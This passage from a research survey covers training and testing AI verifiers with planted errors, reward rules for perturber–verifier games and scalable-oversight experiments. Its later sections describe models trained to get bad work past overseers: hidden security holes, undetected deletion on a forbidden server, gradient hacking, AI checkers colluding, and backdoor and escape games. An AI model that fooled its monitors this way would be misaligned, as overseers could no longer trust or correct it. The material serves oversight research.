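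It is unclear whether the perturber has to learn during the game. A frozen perturber, which didn't learn, did badly, and this suggests that the errors have to adapt to the solver. But GPT-5 didn't learn during the game either, and training on its errors worked almost as well as the full game, so a strong perturber may be enough without adaptation. It is also unclear whether the frozen perturber kept writing new errors or the solver practised on a fixed set.

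### Why the two experiments can't settle the question

| | Wu and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning plus imitation of repairs |
| Perturber | Fixed program | The model itself, which keeps learning |
| Models | 1 to 1.5 billion parameters | Reasoning models, 1.5 to 8 billion |
| Training task | Multiplication and Sudoku | Competition maths |
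| Test on natural errors | Admit and correct a wrong step | Explain another model's error, or correct a solution labelled incorrect |

Any of these differences could explain the contrast. Size alone is an unlikely explanation, because GASP also worked on models with 1.5 billion parameters. The models' earlier training is a more plausible one. GASP's smallest model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, had already been trained on the long reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, which often includes corrections. Tsui found that two Llama models trained on the same kind of data had a much smaller blind spot for errors in their own answers.

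Wu and colleagues suggest that their result helps explain why reinforcement learning on a model's own errors works so well. GASP can't confirm this because its training errors were planted.

*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning on a fixed set of natural errors. It started from the same model as GASP's smallest and trained it to continue from the opening part of its own wrong solutions. When the trained model was later given the first 30% of a wrong solution, its accuracy fell by 6.5 points, compared with 12.0 points for the untrained model. This suggests that a fixed set of a model's own errors can be useful under reinforcement learning. However, the first 30% of a correct solution raised the trained model's accuracy by only 12.1 points, compared with 20.0 for the untrained model,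 perhaps because training had made it too ready to abandon good work.

In *DenoiseRL*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) kept the training method the same and varied the source of the bad openings. Average accuracy on five reasoning benchmarks was 42.2% with a weaker model's errors, 40.7% with the model's own earlier errors and 40.5% with random text, compared with 39.6% for ordinary reinforcement learning. The model's own errors did the most damage early in training, but their effect faded faster than that of the weaker model's errors. These differences in accuracy are small, and the benchmarks don't measure whether a model notices errors.

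### An experiment that could isolate the cause

A better experiment would start every run from the same model and compare four sources of error:

- a fixed program that plants errors
- a perturber that keeps learning
- the model's own natural errors from before training
- the model's own natural errors, collected again as it changes

Each source would be used to train one version by imitation and another by reinforcement learning, making eight versions. All eight would use the same problems, number of errors and amount of computation, and each would be run several times. Multiplication would suit this comparison well because a program can check every step, including those with natural errors.

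The test would cut solutions off after a natural error made by the trained model, the original model or an unrelated model. It would also cut some solutions off after a correct step, to count false alarms. It would score recognizing an error separately from correcting it. It would present each solution once as the model's own and once as a user's, to show how far the results apply to an overseer.

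If imitation is the problem, training on the fixed program's errors should help with natural errors under reinforcement learning but not under imitation. If the source of the errors is the problem, natural errors should work better than planted ones under both methods. If newly collected errors work better than old ones, that would support the explanation Kumar and colleagues favour, that a model stops making the errors it practised on.

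A smaller test could check Wu and colleagues' explanation without any new training. Researchers would find a carrying error that one of the models makes naturally, then plant the same kind of error at a step the model usually gets right. If the model notices only the planted error, the type of error can't explain the difference.

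## What the reward rules encourage: the cases compared

In this table, s is the share of attempts in which the verifier catches a planted error or a fixer repairs it.

| Game | What the perturber does | Validity check | Perturber's reward | Verifier's or fixer's reward | What the verifier or fixer sees | Clean text in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT, OpenAI | People edit a program | Their own judgement | None | Human rankings of critiques | Question and code | Share unclear |
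| Proof checker, George | A fixed model edits a proof | None reported | None | Up to 1 for confidence near the truth | Proof | Included |
| Yes-or-no game, Anil and colleagues | Argues for "yes" | Known answer | More as the verifier leans to "yes" | For the right answer | Question and message | Questions where "yes" is true |
| Prover–verifier game, Kirchner and colleagues | Writes a whole solution | Known final answer | For wrong solutions that score above average | For ranking correct solutions above wrong ones | Problem and solution | Half |
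| SPC, Chen and colleagues | Alters one step | A solver's success rate | +1 or −1 | +1 or −1 | Problem and steps so far | Included |
| Hide and Seek Game, Zou and colleagues | Writes a whole solution | Known final answer | For being wrong, more if correction fails | For the right verdict, more if correction succeeds | Solution and reference answer | Almost none |
| Hallucination Self-Play, Yang and colleagues | Writes an unsupported answer | Two gates | 1 − s, or 0 if s = 0; −1 for evasion | 1 for the right verdict | Question, passages and answer | Half |
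| BugLab, Allamanis and colleagues | Picks one edit from a list | None | More for bugs the verifier handles badly | For the right repair or "no bug" | Function | Included |
| Self-Play SWE-RL, Wei and colleagues | Edits several files | Tests | 1 − 1.8s, or −0.8 if s = 0; −1 if invalid | +1 if all tests pass, −1 if not | Project and missing tests | None |
| Anchored Self-Play, Choi and colleagues | Edits a program | Tests | 1 if repaired sometimes but not always, plus a realism bonus | For passing the tests | Program and test output | None |
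| SWE-growth, Liang and colleagues | Edits a project | Tests | 1 for most bugs a teacher repairs more often | For passing the tests | Project | None |
| Error injection, Wu and colleagues | A program alters single steps | Fixed rules | None | None, learns by imitation | Its own solution so far | Four-fifths of solutions |
| GASP, Li and colleagues | Rewrites a tenth of the reasoning | None | 1 − solver's reward | 1 for the right final answer | Altered reasoning | Share unclear |

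Among the games with a learning perturber, an important difference is what it earns for a real error that the verifier never catches.

### Three errors under two rules

Suppose a perturber has planted three real errors. The verifier never catches the first, catches the second 20% of the time, and catches the third 90% of the time. Under Chen and colleagues' zero-sum rule, the perturber gains 1 for each miss and loses 1 for each catch, so the second error earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. Under Yang and colleagues' learnability reward, it earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

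The table treats the catch rates as exact. Its last column gives the chance that eight attempts by the verifier all produce the same verdict.

| Catch rate | Zero-sum reward | Learnability reward | Self-Play SWE-RL's version | Eight identical verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | −0.8 | 100% |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 17% |
| 90% | −0.8 | 0.1 | −0.62 | 43% |

The zero-sum rule rewards the perturber most for an error the verifier never catches. A verifier trained by group comparison learns nothing from that error, because all eight attempts get the same reward, −1. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls such a set of attempts a "silent group". *DAPO* (2025) describes a training system that discards these groups and keeps sampling until it has a full batch of useful ones. This saves computation, but it can't help if the perturber writes only errors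 the verifier never catches.

Perturbers often train by group comparison too, which makes the learnability reward and the zero-sum rule more alike than they look in the table. If every error in the group is real and the verifier sometimes catches each one, 1 − 2s and 1 − s give the same advantages (apart from the tiny constant in the divisor). Under this kind of training, the two rules differ mainly in the learnability reward's exception for errors that the verifier never catches.

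Whether those errors are useless also depends on how the verifier learns. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen a right verdict that the verifier sometimes reaches by itself. Kirchner and colleagues instead use the known labels to train the verifier to score correct solutions above wrong ones. The strength of each correction to the scores is

1 − σ(V(correct) − V(wrong))

which is 0.88 when the wrong solution leads by 2 points and 0.12 when the correct one does. The most deceptive solutions therefore have about seven times as much effect, and it makes sense to pay the prover for writing them. The label doesn't explain what is wrong, though, so the verifier may learn to recognise the prover's style instead of the mistake.

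Chen and colleagues' training falls somewhere in between. They subtract the average reward of all the verifier's training samples, which is 0 because half the verdicts are right. So a missed error still counts as −1, and training makes that verdict less likely. But if the verifier has never caught the error, training has no good critique of it to make more likely.

### The errors a learnability reward leaves out

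A learnability reward has the opposite drawback. The errors that the verifier never catches matter most for oversight, but Yang and colleagues' perturber gets no reward for them, just as it gets none for a claim that fails the gates. It therefore learns to write other errors. The verifier could end up catching nearly every error in the game while still being unable to catch the kinds it missed before.

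Those blind spots might shrink anyway. A verifier that practises on errors it catches 20% of the time may begin to catch related errors it used to miss, and the perturber can then earn a reward for planting those too. This seems plausible when errors differ only in degree, such as slips in longer and longer calculations. It is less plausible for a kind of mistake the verifier doesn't understand at all, since practice on other mistakes may never teach it to catch that kind.

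*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) makes a similar objection to DAPO. With a fixed number of attempts, the hardest tasks usually produce silent groups, so discarding these groups concentrates training on tasks of middling difficulty. More attempts can rescue some of the hard tasks. According to *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), the average number of attempts needed to get at least one success and one failure is

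1 ÷ (p(1 − p)) − 1

where p is the chance of success. This comes to about 5 attempts for an error with a 20% catch rate, 10 for one with a 10% catch rate and 100 for one with a 1% catch rate. If the catch rate is exactly zero, no number of attempts is enough.

The number of verdicts per claim also affects which errors the perturber learns to write. With ten verdicts, Yang and colleagues' perturber gets the most reward when its errors are caught about 23% of the time. With 100, the best-rewarded catch rate would fall to about 4.5%, but scoring each claim would take ten times as much compute.

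A designer can also set the target catch rate directly. In an appendix, Wei and colleagues consider the reward sᵃ(1 − s)ᵇ, which peaks at s = a ÷ (a + b) if s is measured accurately. With a = 1 and b = 4, the perturber does best at a catch rate of 20%. This reward is still zero for an error that the verifier never catches.

Games may not need to discourage those errors so strongly. Wei and colleagues found that the fixer's success rate hardly mattered in the perturber's reward. They suggest that problems of the wrong difficulty make training less efficient but don't harm the fixer. If that also holds for verifiers, a game can tolerate some errors that the verifier never catches, as long as the labels are right and the perturber keeps writing other errors too.

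A designer with a reliable validity check could also save these errors and train on them as labeled examples, as Kirchner and colleagues do. If the check is unreliable, many of the supposed errors will be harmless edits that the verifier was right to accept.

### Why the perturber needs a validity check

Without a validity check, a perturber can do best by leaving the text correct, as Yang and colleagues found before they added the gates. The zero-sum rule has the same weakness. If the verifier wrongly flags a harmless edit 10% of the time, that edit earns 0.8 under the zero-sum rule and 0.9 under the learnability reward. Under either rule, the perturber earns less for a real error that the verifier catches 20% of the time.

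An imperfect check may stop working as the verifier improves, so it needs to be most reliable when the verifier is strongest. Suppose an edit that fails the check earns 0, and the check lets through a share e of harmless edits. Under the learnability reward, a harmless edit earns 0.9e on average. When the perturber's real errors earn 0.8, harmless edits earn more only if e is above 89%. Once the verifier catches 90% of the real errors, those errors earn only 0.1, and harmless edits earn more if e is above 11%.

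A larger penalty for failing the check helps. If a failed edit earned −1 instead of 0, the 11% threshold would rise to about 58%. Chen and colleagues' zero-sum rule has the lower threshold because a failed edit earns the perturber no less than an error that the verifier catches. Self-Play SWE-RL gives an invalid bug a slightly lower reward than one the fixer always repairs.

### How much text should be clean

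A verifier can win by always answering "wrong" unless enough of the texts are clean. The table compares two verifiers that each give one fixed answer with a third that catches 70% of errors and raises false alarms on 10% of clean texts. Each verifier earns +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for an incorrect one.

| Clean texts | Always "wrong" | Always "correct" | Verifier that reads the text |
|---|---|---|---|
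| 0% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| 90% | −0.80 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

Always answering "wrong" still gets a higher average reward than reading the text when 20% of the text is clean, and so does always answering "correct" when 90% is clean. With an even mix, the average reward equals recall minus the false-alarm rate, so either fixed answer averages zero. This is a good reason to train on an even mix, even if errors are much rarer in use.

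Kirchner and colleagues' verifier can't gain by marking every solution wrong, because lowering both scores in a pair doesn't change the comparison between them. The verifier learns which of two solutions is more likely to be correct, but someone still has to choose the score below which a solution gets flagged.

### Paying for the location or a correction

When half the proofs are altered, a verifier that guesses at random gives the right verdict half the time. If it must also name the altered line in a ten-line proof, guessing both succeeds on only 5% of altered proofs. Rewarding the verifier for locating the error makes guessing much less effective and encourages critiques that a person can check quickly.

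However, the designer needs to know where the error is, which is difficult when the perturber writes a whole solution. Even when the exact location is known, requiring the verifier to match it can be too strict. In the altered proof about odd numbers, the error is in line 3, but a verifier that points out the contradiction in line 4 has also found a real problem.

Partial credit can help with this. Yang and colleagues mention an earlier method that rewards a verifier with the F1 score between the passages it marks and those people marked. Suppose a 100-word answer contains a 10-word error, and the score counts overlapping words. Marking exactly those 10 words scores 1, marking 20 words that include them scores 0.67, and marking the whole answer scores 0.18.

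Rewarding corrections encourages useful diagnoses, but a verifier that knows the answer, as in the Hide and Seek Game, can earn the reward by revealing the answer. Rewarding only corrections also doesn't discourage false alarms. A fixer that made needless changes to a working program would still get the full reward under a rule that only checked whether the tests passed. A game meant to train an overseer should therefore also reward it for leaving error-free text alone.

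### RLAC: looking for faults in sincere work

A game can also train a critic without planted errors. In *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a generator model tries to write an accurate biography or a working program. The critic names something specific that is likely to be wrong, such as a false claim or a test that the program would fail. An external check, which uses Wikipedia for biographies, then determines whether the critic is right.

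The critic earns 1 if the fault is real and 0 if it isn't, and the generator earns the reverse. The generator gains by making fewer mistakes that the critic can find, whereas a perturber gains by making mistakes that are harder to find.

RLAC's main benefit was that it needed far fewer fact checks in training. To train Qwen3-8B to write eight-sentence biographies, RLAC used about 77,000 checks, while FactTune-FS, which checks every claim, used 439,000. RLAC was also slightly more accurate, with 88.9% of claims correct compared with 86.7%. Its biographies had slightly fewer correct claims each (24.3 compared with 25.1), but also fewer incorrect ones (3.0 compared with 3.8).

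RLAC also did slightly better on code. Its generator, based on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, averaged 56.6 across several programming benchmarks, compared with 55.9 for a method that rewarded the generator for passing a fixed set of tests. RLAC used 9% as many training problems.

Two further experiments show that the method depends on an informative external check and a critic that keeps learning. When the check gave random answers, accuracy on biographies fell slightly below that of the untrained model. When the critic stopped learning, the generator learned to avoid the faults the critic looked for. On code, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the share for a critic that kept learning stayed above 39%.

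RLAC avoids some problems with planted errors. The critic practises on natural errors, and it can't win by objecting to everything because each false complaint earns 0. But the critic must always name a possible fault, so it never practises accepting good work. The results also measure the generator's improvement rather than the share of its errors that the critic found.

RLAC is weakest on the errors the critic misses. If a biography contains a false date and the critic questions a different claim that is true, the generator earns 1 and the false date goes unnoticed. In a game with planted errors and a reliable validity check, the designer would know the verifier had missed something.

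## Testing an overseer with planted errors

Planted errors can measure a verifier as well as train one, since the tester can count how many the verifier catches. A perturber that learns can also search for errors the verifier misses. The same test works on any form of oversight, including a team of people with AI assistants.

### Training a model to get past its overseer

In 2023, two AI safety researchers proposed that developers test their oversight with planted errors before relying on it. They had in mind a capable model whose work the developer can't fully judge. Such a model might write code for the datacentre it runs in and add a security hole that reviewers wouldn't notice, so training on their approval would reward sabotage.

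The researchers call oversight "locally adequate" for a particular model and task if it can identify the model's harmful actions on that task, at least when the model knows they are harmful. To test this, the developer trains a variant of the model to do work that the overseer approves of but the developer knows is bad. The developer is searching for a model that can get past the oversight, rather than for inputs that make a model fail, as in most adversarial tests.

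The developer may have no way to tell when the failure it fears has happened, so it needs to train the variant on a stand-in that is easy to check. In the datacentre example, the variant has to write code that looks fine to reviewers but, when run, deletes a particular file on a server it isn't allowed to use. The hard part is getting into the server without alerting the reviewers. A real attack would require that too, so a model that can delete the file undetected can probably also carry out a real attack.

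The researchers also suggest other ways to establish the truth:

- The developer can check some of the work much more carefully than usual.
- It can choose a similar task on which experts know more, and limit the overseer to the information it would have on the real task. To test oversight of political forecasts, for instance, it could use a past event and hide the outcome from the overseer.
- It can train two models to give contradictory answers that both win approval. At least one answer must be wrong, even if nobody knows which.

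The two-model method can reveal a failure but can't rule one out. If the overseer pushes every model towards the same wrong answer, the two models will agree and the test will miss the failure.

If researchers try hard but can't train a model to commit the stand-in failure and still pass review, they would conclude that the oversight is adequate for that model and task. This conclusion holds only if the stand-in is no harder to get past review than the real failure, and if training would bring out the ability to deceive in any model that has it.

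One reader questioned the second condition because a model might interfere with its own training (gradient hacking) and so appear unable to fool the overseer. The researchers replied that a model would need more skill for this than for tasks like predicting how training on one example would change its own workings. A developer could test for those simpler skills throughout training and get a warning first. This is a sensible precaution, but it works only if the simpler skills appear before gradient hacking does.

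Another reader thought the proposal assumed that weak and strong models fail in similar ways. The researchers answered that they would run the test on the actual model, in every setting where the developer plans to use it. This avoids the assumption but takes a lot of work, because the developer must run a new test for each new model and use.

The researchers had a weaker answer for oversight that itself uses AI. The AI assistants might collude with the model they are checking, so the test has to train all of them together to deceive. The researchers found counterexamples to every formal version of this test they tried, though they considered the counterexamples unrealistic. One of the researchers later regretted how little experimental work had followed the proposal.

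### A model paid to fool a flawed judge

A 2025 experiment tested the idea on a simplified version of Codenames, a word-guessing party game. Each round has six good words and four bad ones. Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, gives a one-word clue. A fixed program then guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue and stops when it picks a bad one. The true score is the number of good words it guesses.

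The overseer is another program, which compares words to estimate how well a clue will do. A sound overseer compares every word it needs to and is always right. The research team also wrote three flawed ones:

- The lazy overseer ignores two of the good words, so it tends to underestimate the score.
- The negligent overseer ignores two of the bad words, so it tends to overestimate.
- The biased overseer halves the similarity of two bad words to the clue, with much the same effect as ignoring them.

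The team compared three forms of supervision. In direct scoring, the overseer estimates the score by itself. In the second form, the model lists the good words it is aiming at, and the overseer decides whether the guesser will pick them all. The third form adds a critic model, which names bad words it predicts the guesser will pick before one of the listed words. The list compensates for laziness in the overseer and the critic for negligence, but neither compensates for bias.

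The adversarial part was an extra incentive. It rewarded the model for satisfying the flawed overseer while doing badly by the standards of a better one, and had no effect where the two agreed. The table shows the average true score over 4,096 games:

| Supervision | Overseer | Ordinary reward | With the extra incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct scoring | Sound | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| Direct scoring | Negligent | 2.78 | 1.73 |
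| Direct scoring | Biased | 2.69 | 1.46 |
| List of words | Negligent | 2.70 | 2.35 |
| List of words | Biased | 2.76 | 2.38 |
| List and critic | Negligent | 2.95 | 2.87 |
| List and critic | Biased | 2.60 | 2.40 |

Under direct scoring, the true score with the negligent overseer fell by more than a third, but the overseer's estimate fell only from 4.22 to 4.00. A developer who saw only the estimates would hardly have noticed the decline. The lazy overseer became more accurate under the incentive because the model's clues got worse, which brought the true score closer to that overseer's low estimates.

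The experiment's result also depended heavily on the adversary. The team replaced the trained model with a simple search, which drew a few random clues and chose the one with the highest reward. When the negligent overseer checked lists of words, the incentive cut the true score from 2.16 to 1.09 for the search, but only from 2.70 to 2.35 for the trained model. Testing only with the trained model would have made this form of supervision seem much safer than it was. The team isn't sure why the search found more to exploit, but suspects that it used quirks in how the guesser measures similarity. When the team added the critic, the search couldn't exploit negligence at all.

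The team wrote these overseers as short programs with deliberate flaws, and the true score was always available. The experiment shows that an adversary can expose a flaw that doesn't show up in the overseer's own scores. It is much weaker evidence that an adversary would find unknown flaws in human reviewers.

### Right verdicts and right reasons

An overseer can also reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason, and a test that only records verdicts would count this as a success. To measure the difference, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, assembled five datasets of long solutions in which experts had checked or described the errors. The errors came from several sources:

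| Dataset | Subject | How the flawed solutions arose |
|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | Mathematics, science and finance | GPT-4 altered expert solutions, and the researchers revised the results |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Graduate-level science | GPT-4 drafted deceptive solutions, and experts revised most of them |
| Python650 | Programming | GPT-4 planted bugs, and tests confirmed them |
| Adversarial MedQA | Medicine | GPT-4 made natural errors on questions it found hard |
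| CELS | Law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 argued for both answers to each question |

The CELS errors fall between planted and natural errors, because the model is told to defend the wrong answer but not to insert a particular mistake.

Planting the errors took a lot of checking. For Modified TheoremQA, Recchia and colleagues began with 187 expert solutions and kept 95, dropping the rest because the original solution was faulty or too brief to verify, or because GPT-4 hadn't introduced a reasonable error. For GPQA Diamond Plus, GPT-4 drafted 198 flawed solutions, and the researchers asked experts to make the flaws subtle enough to fool a non-expert with internet access. The experts changed 165 of the drafts.

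They then tested eight models from 2024 and 2025. Each model had to say whether a solution or sentence was flawed and, if so, what was wrong with it. A Claude model judged whether its description matched the expert's. The table compares the best model with human experts on describing the error:

| Dataset | Best model | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | 80.4% | 34.4% |
| CELS, law | 81.9% | 58.7% |
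| CELS, surgery | 81.9% | 84.6% |
| CELS, Lojban | 86.6% | 86.7% |

Experts clearly outperformed the models only in Lojban, and even there OpenAI's o3 matched them. Their lead in surgery is well within the margin of error. The models are now more than a year old, so these results probably understate what current models can do. The low human score in medicine comes from clinicians working individually, and Recchia and colleagues note that a panel might have done better.

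Models and people both struggled most with arguments that reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reason. The best model identified the flaw in 40.1% of these arguments, and the human programmers did so in 26.4%. Self-Play Critic's validity check discards similar errors.

Recchia and colleagues warn that the errors in their datasets may differ from those a deceptive model would make. The datasets test whether an overseer understands what is wrong with a solution, but nobody searched them for the kinds of errors that particular overseer tends to miss.

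### From 30% to 99% on policy papers

The highest catch rates come from tests on research papers. In *Verifying the Verifiers: Towards Autonomous Policy Evaluation*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) study papers that estimate the effects of policies such as taxes and subsidies. They had used AI to write 1,000 of these papers between January and April 2026 and couldn't afford to have people check them all. So they classified the errors such papers can contain and measured how many of those errors AI verifiers find.

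By February 2026 the best models caught about five in six of the errors, up from around 30% for the first reasoning models about eighteen months earlier. In July OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol reached 99%. The lowest price of catching half the errors fell about 90-fold in a year.

The errors were almost certainly planted. The 99% comes from a pool of papers with a single error each, and a separate test uses papers with two. Researchers can hardly guarantee such numbers unless they put the errors in themselves. Natural papers wouldn't fit the design anyway. When the two economists ran an AI verifier on their 1,000 papers, it called none of them error-free and reported a severe error in 842, according to Hindustan Times' *AI is swallowing maths. Is economics next?*

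Recall fell when a paper contained more than one error, as most of these papers apparently do. The verifiers' stated confidence was also too unreliable to use in deciding which papers a person could skip.

The 99% recall also doesn't measure false alarms. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had an expert judge the findings to measure precision, the share of reported errors that are real. But they did this for Codex 5.5 high, which had the best recall when they chose it, not for the model that later reached 99%. A newer model could reach higher recall partly by reporting more errors, real or not, so the precision measured for Codex 5.5 high may not apply to it.

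Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* describes a similar result with medical papers. The experiment reused three clinical-trial papers in which researchers had planted errors for a 2008 study of peer review. Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors, compared with 27% for the 607 human reviewers in the original study. The comparison is unfair to the reviewers, because nobody had asked them to list every error and some may have stopped once they found one serious enough to reject the paper.

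Natural errors in published papers have been much harder to find. The economist Alexis Akira Toda gave several models four published papers in economic theory, each with an error that Toda had helped to identify or correct. No model located a true error without substantial human guidance, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026). The test covered only four papers, the models predate Codex 5.6 Sol, and a flaw in a theorem may be harder to spot than one in a statistical analysis. Even so, the result is a good reason not to treat 99% as the catch rate for natural errors.

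### When errors are rare

Self-Play Critic's final PRM800K results show how much false alarms matter when errors are rare. It caught 76.9% of the wrong steps and accepted 74.8% of the correct ones, so it raised false alarms on 25.2%. If w is the share of steps that are wrong, then

share of flags that are right = 0.769w ÷ (0.769w + 0.252(1 − w))

Suppose the verifier checks 1,000 steps, of which 20 are wrong. It catches 0.769 × 20, or about 15, and raises 0.252 × 980, or about 247, false alarms. Only about 6% of its flags are right. The same verifier looks very different on other mixtures:

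| Wrong steps in 1,000 | Caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 385 | 126 | 75% |
| 100 | 77 | 227 | 25% |
| 20 | 15 | 247 | 6% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 252 | 0.3% |

Even if the verifier caught all 20 wrong steps, only 7.5% of its flags would be right. For half of them to be right at its present recall, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 25.2% to about 1.6%. A planted-error benchmark that reports only recall therefore omits the false-alarm rate, which matters most to whoever has to read the flags.

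The verifier is more useful when it accepts a step. It accepts about 738 of the 1,000 steps, and fewer than five of those are wrong, so an accepted step has a 0.6% chance of being wrong instead of 2%. These figures assume that both rates stay the same as errors become rarer, but the rates may change because the few errors left in careful work are likely to be subtle.

People can measure a checker's false alarms on real work without planting errors, because they only need to review what it flags. For *To Err Is Human* (2025), experts reviewed 316 possible mistakes that an AI checker had reported in published AI papers and confirmed 263 of them, or 83.2%. This gives the checker's precision but not its recall, because nobody knows how many mistakes it missed. Planted errors can show its recall on real work only if it catches natural errors about as often as planted ones.

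### What a high catch rate supports

A high catch rate is evidence that the verifier tested is good at finding errors like those in the test, in the same kind of text. If a verifier catches all 300 errors drawn at random from some source, its miss rate for that source is probably below 1%, because a verifier that missed 1% would catch all 300 only about 5% of the time. The calculation doesn't apply to errors from other sources.

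The share of planted errors a verifier catches doesn't show how many natural errors it misses. Suppose it catches 80% of the errors planted in a batch of papers, and experts confirm that it also found 40 errors that were already there. If it catches 80% of natural errors too, the batch contained about 50 of them and ten remain undetected. If it catches only 20% of natural errors, the batch contained 200 and 160 remain undetected.

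A low catch rate is easier to interpret than a high one. If the planted errors are real, each miss demonstrates a weakness, and an adversary that gets bad work approved has shown that the oversight can fail. When an adversary fails, the strength of the evidence depends on the effort and skill behind the attempt. The search in the Codenames experiment was an easy check on this, and using several kinds of adversary would be a sensible minimum for any serious test. A strong enough adversary is harder to find when the model under review is more capable than anything available to test the overseer.

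To find out how many natural errors the verifier misses, someone has to check work that it accepted. In the example with 20 wrong steps in 1,000, an expert would have to read about 160 accepted steps to find a wrong one. A developer could feasibly do this for a sample and compare the result with the miss rate on planted errors. If the verifier misses natural errors much more often, the planted ones are too easy or of the wrong kind.

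## When the model being checked is stronger than the checker

The hopeful view of scalable oversight is that a verifier can be somewhat weaker than the model it checks and still catch its mistakes. This assumes that checking work is easier than producing it, and that as models improve, developers can use them to build better perturbers and retrain the verifier on harder errors.

### When checking is easier than producing

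Anyone who knows school algebra can check the four-line proof about odd numbers, however capable its author. Bowkis and colleagues call such tasks "crisp" because they have clear criteria for success and experts reliably agree on the answer. "Fuzzy" tasks lack clear criteria, though some are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. Fuzzy tasks are a problem when human judgement is systematically flawed, as it is in deciding what a test of today's models implies about the safety of a more advanced one. Judging such a conclusion may be no easier than reaching it. Planting errors doesn't solve this problem, because the validity check would need the same judgement.

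Even on tasks with clear right answers, a verifier can catch a smaller share of errors as the other model improves. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of automatic checkers used as rewards. In one study, the recall of a verifier with no answer key fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers got stronger. The verifier also raised false alarms on 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. Recall presumably fell because the stronger model had stopped making obvious mistakes, so the same verifier had only subtle ones to find.

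Some errors may be too hard for either model to find. An obfuscated argument is a long argument with a false conclusion in which nobody, perhaps not even its author, can find the flaw. When a perturber alters one step, the location of the flaw is always known, so these games give a verifier no practice with obfuscated arguments. In a forum comment, Irving, a co-author of both the original debate proposal and Bowkis and colleagues' paper, writes that scalable oversight experiments have been too underpowered to detect the problem.

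A better procedure might make up for a weaker checker, but there is little evidence for this so far. *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark of AI safety research code, some of it with planted flaws, on which people do poorly. Adding a debate helped the judge little or not at all. Having many agents each investigate one possible flaw raised the score by about 0.09, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but that gain is within the noise.

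### Ratings in four oversight games

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how fast oversight fails as the gap grows. They had language models play four games between an overseer, the "Guard", and an opponent trying to defeat oversight, the "Houdini". Each model received separate ratings for the two roles on the Elo scale, which comes from chess:

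Guard's chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) ÷ 400))

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance, and a rating 400 points lower gives it about 9%.

The team then compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and level off once the model plays perfectly. A simple counting game with a known best strategy showed this pattern. The final plateau matters for tasks with clear-cut answers, because a verifier that already checks them perfectly can still do so when its opponent improves.

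The four oversight games gave very different results:

| Game | Guard's rating as general capability rises | Houdini's rating | Oversight success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, before a judge | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | Rises faster than Houdini's | Rises | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code, a code audit | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames, a role-played AI escape | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

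In Wargames, added capability helped the Guard and did little for the Houdini. Oversight still failed about nine times in ten, so the Houdinis must have started with a large advantage.

In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. Smaller steps make each stage easier, but every stage has to succeed. Suppose a Guard has a 300-point rating advantage over an equally capable Houdini, and each extra point of general capability adds one point to either side's rating in the game. If Houdini is 400 points more capable in general, the Guard is 100 points behind and wins 36% of the time. If the gap is split into two equal steps, the Guard is 100 points ahead at each, so it wins each 64% of the time and both 41% of the time. With four steps, the overall chance falls to 33%. If the Guard has no starting advantage, nesting lowers the chance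 of success, from 9% with one step to 6% with two.

Training on planted errors could create that starting advantage. Engels and colleagues used existing models without training them for either role, so their results don't show how much such training would help.

Backdoor Code is the closest of the four to the planting games, since the Houdini puts a hidden fault into a program and the Guard looks for it. Its ratings seem the most discouraging, but they combine two skills, because a Houdini wins only if its fault works and the Guard misses it. Stronger models more often produced faults that worked, which corresponds to passing the validity check in a planting game, but their working faults were no more likely to escape the Guard.

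The 10.0% success rate for oversight must come from extending the fitted lines beyond the pairings tested, because even the strongest Houdinis did not win much more than half their games against the weakest Guards. The trend might not hold that far. Once nearly all of a model's faults work, it can improve further only by hiding them better, which the stronger models in this experiment didn't do. On the other hand, Engels and colleagues say the faults were often obvious to people, so the experiment may have been too easy to show how well a much stronger model could hide one.

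### The errors that remain after training on approval

The ratings describe models told to defeat oversight, but Bowkis and colleagues worry about a model that isn't trying to deceive anyone. They consider AI agents that do alignment research, where each generation supplies the evidence that the next one is safe. Training those agents on human approval leaves in place the errors that reviewers miss.

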